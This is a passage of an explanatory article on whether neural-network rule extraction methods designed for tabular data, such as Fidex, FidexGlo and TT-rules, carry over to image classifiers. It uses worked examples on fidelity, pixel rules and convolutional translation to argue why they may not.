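# Do rule extraction methods designed for tabular data transfer to images?

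## What is rule extraction, and what would it mean for it to transfer to images?

Rule extraction methods derive if-then rules that reproduce the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. The model is usually a neural network, which has thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has revived in recent years as people have again begun to worry about models they cannot inspect.

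Most of this work concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a variable with the same meaning in every row. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed 132 extraction methods and found that the vast majority take tables of numbers as input. An image is also an array of numbers, so the same methods could be tried on images, but whether they work depends largely on what counts as working.

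### A rule and the network behind it

Suppose a clinic trains a small network on its records to sort patients into high and low risk of diabetes. The records have columns for age, blood glucose and body-mass index (BMI). An extraction method then produces this rule: if age is at least 50 and glucose is at least 110, the patient is at high risk.

This is a propositional rule, meaning that its conditions test named variables with fixed meanings. Each condition in the "if" part is an antecedent, so the rule has two. A second rule might cover patients whose BMI is at least 35 and whose glucose is at least 100. Together, the two form a rule set in which a patient is at high risk if they meet both conditions of at least one rule, and at low risk otherwise. Logicians call this form, an "or" of "and" clauses, disjunctive normal form (DNF).

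The rule would classify a 54-year-old woman with a glucose of 112 and a BMI of 19 as high risk, but the network would classify her as low risk because her low BMI brings its score below the threshold. The rule would therefore be wrong as a description of the network for this patient, even if she developed diabetes the next year.

That is why the field keeps two measures apart. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the rules give the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network. Imagine a poor network, right on only 700 of 1,000 patients, and a rule set that agrees with it on 950:

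| | Rules agree with network | Rules differ from network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 670 | 30 | 700 |
| Network wrong | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Fidelity is 95%. The rules agree with the network on 670 patients it classifies correctly and differ from it on 20 it gets wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the rules are right on those 20 as well, which makes 690 patients in total, an accuracy of 69%. The rules describe the network well, but the network is inaccurate, so they would be bad rules for a doctor to use.

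Accuracy can also be mistaken for fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which presents a system for extracting rules from deep networks, infers high fidelity from similar accuracy, about 94% for the rules and over 95% for the networks. But two classifiers can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different cases. Accuracies of 94% and 95% are compatible with any fidelity between 89% and 99%. The inference is safe enough when both accuracies are close to 100%, but weakens quickly below that.

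Coverage is the number or share of cases that satisfy a rule's conditions. If 240 of the 1,000 patients are at least 50 years old and have a glucose of at least 110, the first rule covers 24% of them. A whole rule set can also leave cases uncovered. When *CORTEX* (2025) compared six rule-based methods on tabular problems, two of them produced rule sets that left some samples uncovered. The fidelity of such a rule set is hard to interpret without knowing how the uncovered cases are handled.

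Terminology varies between papers. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "completeness" to mean coverage, while *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses both "fidelity" and "completeness" to mean that only one function could obey all the rules.

Extracted rules can sometimes match a trained network exactly, so the description of the gap between them as irreducible in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) is too strong as a general claim. A network with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight possible input combinations, and a list of eight rules reproduces it exactly. With twenty such inputs, the list would need more than a million rules. The practical difficulty is keeping the rules both faithful to the network and short, and it grows with the number of inputs.

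### Looking inside the network, or only at its answers

The standard classification of extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). The paper proposes five criteria: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to find them, how easily the method carries over to other networks, and translucency, or how much the method uses the network's internal structure. Later authors have mostly used translucency, which divides the methods into three classes.

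Pedagogical methods learn rules from pairs of inputs and the network's outputs, without examining its internal workings. The classic example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). TREPAN queries the network and uses the outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the inputs. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a rule. Because TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, it applies in principle to any classifier.

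Decompositional methods extract rules for each unit of the network and then chain them together. For example, suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, weighted 3, 2 and 2, and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 3.5. It takes at least two inputs to exceed that threshold, and any two will do, so the unit follows the rule "if at least two of the three inputs are on". A simple algorithm finds this rule by trying every subset of the inputs. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, which is why *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) observes that decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks.

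They also assume that an individual hidden unit (one between the input and the output) stands for something meaningful, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues question. Networks often spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts. A rule about a single unit can then be correct and still have no sensible translation.

Eclectic methods use information from inside the network but write rules that connect its inputs directly to its outputs. DEDEC, for example, analyses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance, then uses the ranking to select inputs for the rules. This class is loosely defined, and Ciatto and colleagues leave it out, sorting their 132 methods into only pedagogical and decompositional groups. Nearly half are pedagogical.

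Explanations can also be global, describing the model over all cases, or local, describing a single prediction. Of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues catalogued, 78 are global. A typical local method generates many slight variations of one case, runs the network on them, and fits a small set of rules to the resulting classifications. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, state that local rules are more faithful than global ones. This is to be expected, since a local rule only has to match the network near one case, but its fidelity there is no evidence that it matches the network on other cases.

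### What a convolutional network does with an image

Most of the older literature covers feedforward networks with at most three hidden layers. The standard network for images in the rule extraction literature is the convolutional neural network (CNN), and its structure matters here because of how it treats position.

A CNN slides small arrays of weights, called filters or kernels, over the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and usually sets negative results to zero. In symbols, the response at row i and column j is

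c(i, j) = f( Σₚ Σ_q w(p, q) · m(i + p, j + q) + b ),

where m holds the pixel values, w the filter's weights, b is the constant, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The grid of responses is the filter's feature map. The weights w do not depend on i or j: the same filter operates everywhere.

A filter two pixels wide, with weights −1 and 1 and no constant, responds where a dark pixel is followed by a bright one. For the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 0, a bright bar on a dark background, the feature map is 0 1 0 0 0 0, with one response at the bar's left edge. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the response moves with it and the map becomes 0 0 1 0 0 0. This property is called translation equivariance, which means that when the input shifts, the feature map shifts by the same amount, except near the border, where part of the object may leave the picture.

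Translation invariance, by contrast, means that the output stays the same when the input shifts. The largest value in the feature map above is 1 for both positions of the bar, so a network that kept only this maximum would be invariant to the move, but it would lose any record of where the bar was.

CNNs do a weaker version of this through pooling. A pooling layer divides the feature map into small windows and keeps one number from each, often the maximum. With windows of two, the first map above becomes 1 0 0 and the second becomes 0 1 0, so a shift of one pixel still changes the output. The output would have stayed the same if the response had moved from the first place in a window to the second. Pooling therefore makes a CNN tolerant of some small shifts, but not invariant to shifts in general.

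A typical CNN ends in one or more dense layers, after several rounds of filters and pooling. Each unit in the first dense layer receives every value of the last feature maps, each with its own weight, so the layer can respond differently to a wheel on the left and the same wheel on the right. The convolutional layers provide equivariance, but this design doesn't guarantee that the CNN gives the same answer for both positions, which depends on what it has learned.

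*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracts rules from CNNs. The antecedents of its rules refer to whole filters, as in "filter 3 is active and filter 6 is not", rather than to individual pixels. The variables of a rule can therefore come from more than one place in a CNN, and the choice affects the later steps of extraction.

### Three tests of transfer

The claim that a tabular method transfers to images can mean one or more of three things, and a method can succeed at one but fail at another.

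The weakest claim is that the algorithm runs on images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels unrolls into a row of 150,528 numbers, which a pedagogical algorithm will accept just as it would accept a patient's record, but it may not finish. A single unit connected to all the pixels of a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, a number with 237 digits. Some methods shorten the search by limiting the number of antecedents per rule, but even with a limit of three, there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels from such a picture. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025), a paper on two newer extraction algorithms, reports the computer scientist Golea's proof that extracting rules from multi-layer networks is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm handles every case quickly as the problem grows. El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider pedagogical methods the most suitable for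 deep networks, but they leave CNNs to future work.

A stronger claim is that the rules stay faithful on images that played no part in their extraction. Ciatto and colleagues build something close to this into their definition. If the original model is an image classifier, someone with the extracted knowledge should be able to classify images of the same sort and expect the same result. Testing on new images is essential because one could write a rule for every training image that lists the exact value of each pixel. If no two images were identical, these rules would have 100% fidelity on the training images but would almost never apply to new ones. Unequal class sizes can also inflate fidelity. If the network labels 90% of the images "no tumour", a single rule that always answers "no tumour" has a fidelity of 90%. Reports of fidelity on images therefore need to include the coverage of the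 rules and the fidelity of that trivial rule.

The most demanding claim is that a person can read the conditions as statements about what the image shows. Ciatto and colleagues' distinction between local and distributed representations explains why this may fail. In a local representation (a different use of the word from "local explanation"), each number has a meaning of its own, as a patient's age does. In a distributed representation, such as pixels, a single number means almost nothing apart from its neighbours. A rule with the condition "age is at least 50 and glucose is at least 110" and one with the condition "the pixel in row 14, column 9 is brighter than 0.6 and the pixel below it is darker than 0.2" both have two antecedents, so they score the same on the usual measures of how comprehensible a rule set is, which are the number of rules and their average length.

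Townsend and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on how to quantify explainability. Some count rules, and others study how people respond to them. A workable requirement is that a viewer should be able to look at a picture and decide whether a rule's condition is true of it, as one can with "there is a wheel". Labelling a filter "wheel" does not meet this requirement by itself, because somebody still has to check that the filter is active on pictures with wheels and inactive on pictures without them.

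## Why do propositional rules fit tables?

A condition such as "glucose is at least 110" is useful in a rule because it means the same thing for every patient. Its meaning stays the same because the clinic enters only glucose readings in the glucose column. Tabular methods rely on this convention when they apply one threshold to every row.

Take three patients from the clinic's table:

| | Age | Glucose | BMI |
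|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 61 | 118 | 31 |
| Ben | 45 | 121 | 27 |
| Carla | 70 | 95 | 24 |

The rule "age is at least 50 and glucose is at least 110" covers only Anna. If the clinic moves the glucose column to the front, the rule still covers only Anna, since it refers to columns by name. A network whose first-layer units receive every input also gives the same answers, provided its weights move with their columns.

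Now suppose somebody shuffles the three numbers separately in each row but leaves the headings in place. Anna's row might become 118, 31, 61. The rule no longer covers her, because the entry under "glucose" is now 31. Of the six possible orders of her numbers, only the original satisfies the rule. Extracting new rules from the shuffled table would not help much, since each column would now mix ages, glucose readings and BMIs. A condition that ignores order, such as "the largest number in the row is at least 110", still picks out Anna and Ben, but only because glucose readings happen to be larger than ages and BMIs.

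Column order does matter to a method that treats neighbouring columns as a group. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, present a system called TT-rules, whose networks slide small filters along a row of yes-or-no columns, much as a CNN slides them over an image. A filter has at most nine inputs, so a program can try every combination and write the filter's behaviour as a formula. In one example, a filter with four inputs switches on only when the fourth is true and the other three are false. The row has five columns: male, went to university, married, born in the US, born in the UK. The filter fits in two places, which gives two rules:

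- born in the US, not male, did not go to university, not married;
- born in the UK, did not go to university, not married, not born in the US.

The last condition is redundant, and TT-rules can remove it. The formula refers only to positions within the filter, and it becomes a propositional rule once column names fill them. If "male" moved to the end of the row, the same filter would produce a rule about unmarried men born in neither country instead of the first rule.

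### Building thresholds into a network

A unit in the first hidden layer of an ordinary network adds up several inputs, so its threshold applies to a combination of columns rather than a single one. For example, it might switch on when age plus glucose exceeds 165. That boundary is a slanted line on a graph of age against glucose. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class such conditions separately, as oblique rules. Rules with separate thresholds on age and glucose can only approximate the line in steps, and a closer approximation needs more rules.

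The discretized interpretable multilayer perceptron (DIMLP), which Bologna and Pellegrini introduced in 1998, avoids slanted boundaries by design. Each input has its own neuron in the first hidden layer, and that neuron receives no other input. In the simplest version, the neuron multiplies the input x by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 2 and a bias of −6, the result 2x − 6 is positive exactly when x is greater than 3. The values 3.1 and 300 both reach the next layer as 1, so no later layer can separate them. This input can therefore change the network's answer only at x = 3.

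The first layer fixes where the network's answer can change, but the later layers determine whether it does change there. Suppose the output neuron multiplies its input by 10 and adds −6. Its result is 4 when x is above 3 and −6 otherwise, so the two sides of the threshold get different classes. If it multiplied by 0 instead, the result would always be −6 and the threshold would have no effect.

One threshold per column is crude, so a DIMLP normally uses a staircase with Θ steps, which approximates the smooth S-shaped function of older networks. *Fidex and FidexGlo* gives the positions for input i as

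h(k) = (1 / wᵢ) · [ (α_min − bᵢ) + (k / Θ) · (α_max − α_min) ], for k = 0, 1, …, Θ,

where wᵢ is the weight, bᵢ the bias, and α_min and α_max the two ends of the staircase, by default −5 and 5. The position for k = 0 is the foot of the staircase, where nothing jumps, so each input has at most Θ thresholds. With a weight of 2, a bias of −6 and 50 steps, they lie at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 5.5.

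Two columns with 50 thresholds each divide the graph into 51 × 51 = 2,601 boxes, and the network gives a single answer throughout each box. A set of propositional rules, one per box, can therefore always match a DIMLP exactly. But four such columns make almost 6.8 million boxes, so extraction methods look for large blocks of boxes that share an answer.

The staircase must be built into the network before training, so the method cannot explain an arbitrary network that has already been trained. In El Mekkaoui and colleagues' terms, the method is "constrained", meaning that it requires a modified network or a special training procedure.

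*Fidex and FidexGlo* also covers support vector machines (SVMs), another kind of classifier. In its SVM model, the staircase follows a fixed layer that subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Putting those weights into the formula gives thresholds from five standard deviations below the mean to five above it. For an age column with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, 50 steps would put the thresholds three years apart. This spacing makes sense only because every number in the column is an age. In the shuffled table, the mean of the first column would mix ages, glucose readings and BMIs.

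Decision trees need no extra layer because each branch normally already tests one column against one threshold. For a collection of trees, the possible thresholds are those used in all the trees' tests.

### How Fidex and FidexGlo choose thresholds

Fidex explains one case at a time. It starts with an empty rule, tries every available threshold on every column, and adds the condition that raises fidelity most. Fidelity here is the share of training cases covered by the rule for which the network's prediction matches the rule's, because a single rule makes no prediction for cases it doesn't cover. Fidex then repeats the search with the new condition in place until the rule reaches the target fidelity, no threshold improves it, or the search reaches its step limit.

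Suppose there are ten training patients, and the first layer allows thresholds only at ages 40 and 50 and at a glucose of 110:

| Patient | Age | Glucose | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 118 | high |
| 2 | 55 | 125 | high |
| 3 | 70 | 111 | high |
| 4 | 52 | 131 | high |
| 5 | 45 | 121 | low |
| 6 | 66 | 92 | low |
| 7 | 58 | 99 | low |
| 8 | 33 | 88 | low |
| 9 | 36 | 104 | low |
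| 10 | 29 | 95 | low |

To explain patient 1, Fidex starts with a rule that predicts "high" for all ten patients and has a fidelity of 40%. Adding "age above 40" would raise the fidelity to 57% (four of seven), "age above 50" to 67% (four of six), and "glucose above 110" to 80% (four of five). Fidex adds the glucose condition, which leaves patient 5 as the only covered patient whom the network classifies as low risk. It then adds "age above 50", which excludes him. The finished rule is "if glucose is above 110 and age is above 50, the risk is high", with a fidelity of 100% and a coverage of four patients.

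FidexGlo produces a global explanation by running Fidex on every training case. Fidex finds the rule above for patients 1 to 4 and "if age is at most 50, the risk is low" for patient 5. For the other five, it finds "if glucose is at most 110, the risk is low", provided ties go to the condition that covers more patients. FidexGlo then accepts rules in order of coverage, highest first, until every training case is covered. The ten runs produce three different rules, and all three are needed to cover the ten patients.

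Because Fidex adds one condition at a time, it can miss conditions that only work together. For example, a network might flag patients who take exactly one of two drugs. If all four combinations of taking or not taking each drug are equally common, the network flags half of all patients. It also flags half of those who take either given drug and half of those who don't. No single condition raises fidelity above 50%, so Fidex stops at once, even though two conditions would reach 100%. Real data are rarely so evenly balanced, but Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Fidex* that the search can end short of its target. They suggest running it again, since random choices in the search can lead to a different rule.

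New cases raise two further difficulties. A case may satisfy rules for different classes, and then FidexGlo keeps only the rules that match the network's own answer. Someone with only the rules could not settle such a case. This procedure also raises the fidelity figure, because a conflict never counts as a disagreement if one of the rules matches the network. Other cases satisfy no rule at all. According to HES-XPLAIN's software manual, *FidexGlo*, the program then calls Fidex to make a new local rule for that case. This gives the user an explanation, but one that was not part of the global rule set.

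### What the search costs

The running times depend on the number of columns d, the number of staircase steps Θ, the number of training cases s, and the maximum number of Fidex steps ρ:

| Algorithm | Running time grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Fidex, for one case | ρ · d · Θ · s |
| FidexGlo, for the whole training set | ρ · d · Θ · s² |
| FidexGlo, for a group of ν networks | ν · ρ · d · Θ · s² |
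| Older DIMLP algorithm | d⁴ · Θ⁴ · s² |

The first formula follows from the search. At each of up to ρ steps, Fidex tries d · Θ thresholds and checks each one against s cases. FidexGlo runs Fidex s times. The older algorithm built a decision tree from the thresholds, turned each path into a rule, and then removed unnecessary antecedents and rules.

Doubling the number of columns doubles FidexGlo's running time but multiplies the older algorithm's by 16. This difference made it practical to try FidexGlo on images. Doubling the number of training cases multiplies both running times by four.

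These formulas are upper limits, and the older algorithm's is very loose. Bologna and colleagues ran that algorithm on Spam, a table of 4,601 emails with 57 columns. With 50 steps, the formula gives about 10²¹ operations, which would take more than 30,000 years at a billion operations per second. The experiment finished, so real tables evidently require far fewer operations than the limit.

FidexGlo's rules there had more conditions in total than the older algorithm's. It produced 289 rules averaging 2.5 antecedents each, while the older algorithm produced 90 rules averaging 5.5. Fidelity was almost the same, at 99.0% and 98.8%. On the smaller tables, FidexGlo also mostly produced more rules with fewer antecedents each, and its fidelity was somewhat higher.

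### Results on four tables

*Fidex and FidexGlo* reports tests on four public datasets, each with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. The researchers split the cases into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. They did this ten times and averaged the results. The repetition matters with tables this small. One rule set for Iris, a table of flower measurements, was right on 100% of its test part, but that part held only 15 flowers.

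The results below are for groups of 25 DIMLP networks with a single hidden layer. Fidex took at most 20 steps per rule, with a target of 100% fidelity on the training cases, and kept only rules that covered at least two of those cases.

| Dataset | Cases | Columns | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Antecedents per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 94.9% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
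| Breast Cancer | 683 | 9 | 97.0% | 96.9% | 99.4% | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Divorce | 170 | 54 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 92.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% | 21.2 | 2.3 |

The largest class makes up only 33% to 65% of the cases, so unequal class sizes don't explain the fidelity. The rule sets are also short enough to read, especially the four or five rules for Iris.

On Ionosphere the rules were more accurate than the networks. The two differed on 2.2% of test cases, and the published averages imply that the rules were right in roughly three out of four of those. But on Heart Disease, a table of 270 patients in Bologna and colleagues' earlier experiments, the rules were less accurate than the DIMLP groups, with 83.3% of cases right against 86.1%.

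Some of these tables are also easy. On the Divorce dataset, one type of SVM gave an average of 2.4 rules with a single antecedent each, and those rules were right 97.7% of the time. High fidelity is easy to reach if one column almost determines the answer.

In another experiment on Ionosphere, Fidex ignored a random share of the columns and thresholds at each step, which saves time. Fidelity, accuracy and the size of the rule sets changed little until the share reached 70% or 80%. At 99%, the rules extracted from random forests (large collections of decision trees) remained faithful, but they covered only 40.9% of the test cases, compared with over 95% at the other settings. The fidelity figure therefore probably doesn't count uncovered cases as disagreements.

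### How far the evidence comes from tables

The four datasets are typical of the field's history. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, write that researchers in the 1990s developed their extraction methods for relatively small datasets, such as Iris. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add that most methods assume discrete inputs, so a continuous column first has to be cut into ranges. In Benamira and colleagues' data, this turns the 8 columns of a California house-price table into 144 yes-or-no columns.

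The share of methods tested only on tables is harder to determine. Ciatto and colleagues counted methods by the input each one takes, not by the data used to test it, so a method that takes a row of numbers could have been tested on unrolled pixels. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic explanation in deep learning, classified 273 studies by type of data, but it starts in 2017 and so leaves out the methods of the 1990s. The individual papers are consistent with the surveys. Bologna and colleagues tested Fidex on four tables in 2024 and named convolutional networks as the next step. A year later, *Fidex and FidexGlo* still described rule extraction from such networks as rare.

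Not all of the tables are small. Benamira and colleagues tested TT-rules on seven, including two DNA datasets with more than 20,000 columns. The method produced about 1,000 rules for one and about 9,000 for the other. 9,000 rules are too many to read in full, and a single rule doesn't settle a case because TT-rules adds up weighted votes from its rules. Still, these datasets have far more columns than the 784 in an unrolled black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, so the number of columns alone cannot be what makes images difficult.

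### Tables that strain the assumption

Values in the same column can have different meanings. If one hospital records glucose in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, the same blood sample appears as 110 in one and about 6.1 in the other. If their records were merged into a single glucose column, the threshold of 110 would fail for every patient from the second hospital. Converting the units solves this problem.

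Linked tables are more troublesome. Suppose the clinic keeps one table of patients and another of prescriptions, where a patient may have no entries or a dozen. A propositional method needs one row per patient, so somebody has to combine the two. One way is to add columns "drug 1", "drug 2" and so on, up to the largest number any patient has, and leave the unused ones blank. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, may then appear under "drug 1" for one patient and "drug 3" for another, so the values don't line up across patients, much as in the shuffled rows, even though the headings are the same.

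If a table has ten drug columns, expressing "the patient takes metformin" requires ten propositional rules, one for each column. Expressing that a patient takes two particular drugs together requires 90, because the first can be in any of the ten columns and the second in any of the remaining nine. A single first-order rule could express "there is a prescription for metformin" without naming a column.

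The usual alternative is to summarise the prescriptions in columns with a fixed meaning, such as "takes metformin" and "highest dose of any drug". Ordinary rules work on these columns, but someone has to choose them in advance, and they lose information. For example, no rule over those two columns can distinguish a patient who takes 500 milligrams of metformin and 1,000 of paracetamol from one who takes 1,000 milligrams of metformin alone, because both take metformin and have a highest dose of 1,000 milligrams.

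Sorting helps in some cases. If the clinic lists prescriptions newest first, "drug 1" always means the most recent one, so the column is a meaningful variable that a rule can test by threshold or category. But when a doctor prescribes something new, every older drug moves one column to the right, and a rule that tests "drug 3" then applies to a different prescription.

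## What happens to a pixel rule when the object moves?

When an object moves within an image, it occupies different columns of the table. If a 28 by 28 image is unrolled into a table row, left to right and top to bottom, pixels 1 to 28 come from the top line, pixels 29 to 56 from the second, and so on. Pixel 305 is the 25th pixel of the 11th line.

Suppose an image contains a bright two-by-two block of pixels whose top left corner is pixel 305. The bright pixels are 305, 306, 333 and 334. If the block moves two pixels to the right, the bright pixels become 307, 308, 335 and 336, and none of the original four is still bright. A person sees the same block in almost the same place, but a rule that requires pixel 305 to be bright no longer covers the image.

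A pixel rule's condition has a fixed meaning because it always concerns the brightness of the same place in the image. That would suit a fixed camera above a car park, where the same pixels always show the same parking space, but not a question about an object that can be anywhere in the image.

Unrolling also hides which pixels are neighbours. Pixels 305 and 333 touch in the image but are 28 columns apart in the row, while 308 and 309 are adjacent in the row but lie at opposite edges of the image. A method that treats every column as a separate variable ignores where pixels lie relative to each other. As with the clinic's columns, rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would change only the pixel numbers in the rules, even though people could no longer recognise anything in the images.

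### Counting the rules

Take a strip of five black-and-white pixels, and suppose that a strip belongs to the class "bar" if at least two neighbouring pixels are bright. The bar can be in four places, and each has its own rule:

- if pixels 1 and 2 are bright, the strip has a bar;
- if pixels 2 and 3 are bright, the strip has a bar;
- if pixels 3 and 4 are bright, the strip has a bar;
- if pixels 4 and 5 are bright, the strip has a bar.

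In this example, a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels belongs to the class exactly when it contains a fully bright 2 by 2 block. The block's top left corner can be in any row or column except the last, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 possible placements. Listing them takes one rule per placement, each with four antecedents. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list would have 223 × 223 = 49,729 rules.

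A cleverer list might seem possible, because a rule may test any pixels it likes and may also require some of them to be dark. But no list is shorter if every condition tests a single pixel and the rules are right on every possible image. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose one of the 729 placements, and take the image in which those four pixels are bright and all the others are dark. This image belongs to the class, so at least one rule covers it.
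2. That rule must require all four pixels to be bright. Suppose it did not require this of the top left one. It cannot require that pixel to be dark, because it covers an image in which the pixel is bright. The rule therefore doesn't mention the pixel, and it would still cover the image if the pixel turned dark. But the image would then have only three bright pixels and no bright block, so the rule would be wrong. The same holds for the other three pixels.
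3. The rule cannot require any other pixel to be bright, because all the others are dark in the image it covers.
4. The pixels that the rule requires to be bright are therefore exactly the four in the chosen placement. Different placements have different sets of four, so no rule can serve two of them, and an exact rule set needs at least 729 rules.

The minimum also applies to a decision tree that tests one pixel at a time, which needs at least 729 paths ending in "block".

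Writing rules for the opposite class and assigning everything else to "bar" or "block" doesn't help. A rule for "no bar" has to require enough dark pixels to break up every neighbouring pair. For the strip of five, there are again four rules, the shortest possible, which require dark pixels at 2 and 4; 1, 3 and 4; 2, 3 and 5; or 1, 3 and 5. For a strip of 28 pixels, it takes 27 rules to describe the strips with a bar and 2,513 to describe those without one.

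*Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difficulty to writing the rules in propositional logic. Propositional logic has no variables, so every condition refers to a particular pixel. A single first-order rule could cover every placement of the block, just as one could cover every drug column.

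### Size and orientation

Objects also vary in size, which increases the number of rules if larger versions need their own. A fully bright 3 by 3 block doesn't need a new rule, because it contains a 2 by 2 block that the existing rules cover. Square outlines of different sizes need separate rules, because no outline contains another. An outline with sides of three pixels fits into the 28 by 28 image in 26 × 26 = 676 places, and outlines with sides of four and five pixels fit in 625 and 576 places. If all three sizes count, then by the same proof an exact rule set needs 1,877 rules.

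Rotation also increases the number of rules needed for shapes that look different when turned. Three pixels of a 2 by 2 block form a small L, which has 729 placements. Quarter-turns produce four different Ls, so recognising all of them takes 2,916 rules. The square outlines look the same after a quarter-turn, so they need no extra rules.

An object that could appear in 500 positions, ten sizes and twelve orientations would need up to 60,000 rules, because these factors multiply. If a class requires two objects that move independently, their numbers of possible placements also multiply, as in the earlier example of patients who take two particular drugs. All these counts assume crisp black-and-white shapes. In a photograph, lighting and background also change the pixels.

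### When fewer rules are enough

The proof requires the rules to be right on all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, but researchers measure fidelity on a much narrower set. Suppose every image is either completely dark or contains one bright block on a dark background. Any bright pixel then shows that a block is present, so 14 × 14 = 196 rules with one antecedent each, testing every second pixel in every second line, will find every block. If the block has only four possible placements, all of which include the same pixel, one rule is enough. These shorter rules depend on the images staying this simple, because one stray bright pixel can make them wrong.

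A single rule can also do well just because one class is much larger, like the rule that always answers "no tumour". If every pixel is bright or dark with equal probability, an image contains about 46 bright blocks on average, so a rule that answers "block" every time would almost always be right.

The number of rules needed in practice therefore depends on how much the objects vary in position and size, and in photographs they vary less than they could. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found a strong bias in the positions and sizes of objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Almost all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. Rules for the middle of the picture would cover many of these photographs, but could fail on a terrier that is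 smaller or off-centre.

Aligning the images reduces the variation further. Moving, resizing and rotating every portrait to put the eyes in the same two places ensures that the pixels there always show part of an eye. Those pixels then behave much more like columns in a table. But a person or a program has to find the eyes first, and the extracted rules don't explain that step.

Correcting for rotation can also depend on correcting for position. *S2P-Net* (2026) presents a network that describes an image by angle and distance from its centre, so that turning an object becomes a shift along the angle axis. This works only if the object is in the middle. Moving objects off-centre by 5% of the image width reduced the accuracy of one version of the network from 93.3% to 86.1%, and that of an ordinary CNN from 100% to 95.8%. But the CNN's accuracy collapsed when the objects shrank, while the accuracy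 of the network version that uses the logarithm of distance barely changed.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) propose a simpler kind of alignment. Their method scores every possible crop of a photograph with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring crop. Two copies of a photograph that differ by a one-pixel shift usually yield the same crop. The formula doesn't need to recognise anything, and even random weights work. For DINOv2, a large image model, the method raised the share of photographs whose label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift from 93.5% to 98.7%, but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

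This makes the answers for a single photograph more stable, but different dogs' eyes still appear in different places, and a set of pixel rules for many photographs would have to account for that.

### How a convolutional network avoids the repetition

A CNN can recognise the bright block using a 2 by 2 filter with five numbers: four weights of 1 and a constant of −3. If all four pixels under the filter are bright, the response is 4 − 3 = 1. With three or fewer bright pixels, the result is zero or negative, so the response is 0. The feature map has 27 × 27 = 729 responses, and their maximum is 1 exactly when the image contains a bright block somewhere.

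On yes-or-no values, taking the maximum is the same as a logical "or", as Burkhardt and colleagues point out. The filter computes an "and" of four pixels. This small network therefore computes the same "or" of 729 "and" clauses as the rule set, but it stores the "and" only once and reuses it at every position. Extracting pixel rules from the network loses this reuse. If the rules must match the network on every image, the same proof shows that at least 729 are needed.

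Sharing a filter also helps the network learn, because training on an image with the block in one corner adjusts the weights that the network uses everywhere else. *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks* (2020) reports an experiment comparing a fully connected network with a network that used convolution and max-pooling and had the same number of parameters. As the number of patterns in each input increased, the fully connected network's performance deteriorated, while the other network's performance was only mildly affected.

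An ordinary CNN shares its filters only across positions, so it may need separate filters for an upright L and one lying on its side. Some networks also share filters across quarter-turns, which can help, but evidently not in every setting. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares one of these networks with its ordinary counterpart. After training on one collection of pet photographs and testing on a different collection of dogs, the network with the extra sharing was ahead by 15.3 percentage points. On a new version of the ImageNet test set, the ordinary network, which had been pretrained, was ahead by 4.5 points.

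The small network keeps only the feature map's maximum, so it is translation invariant as long as the block stays inside the image. Azulay and Weiss show that the feature map's sum would also be invariant, provided that moving the object shifts the responses without changing their values.

Most large CNNs break this condition by skipping positions to save computation. The distance from one position to the next is called the stride. With a stride of two, the filter in the example would visit only every second row and column, starting from the first, and produce 14 × 14 = 196 responses instead of 729. The network would then detect a single block in 196 placements and miss it in the other 533.

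An exact rule set for this network would have 196 rules, one for each placement that it detects. The simpler description "there is a bright block somewhere" would define the class correctly, but it would not explain the network faithfully, because the network misses the block in 533 of the 729 single-block images.

### How far real networks ignore position

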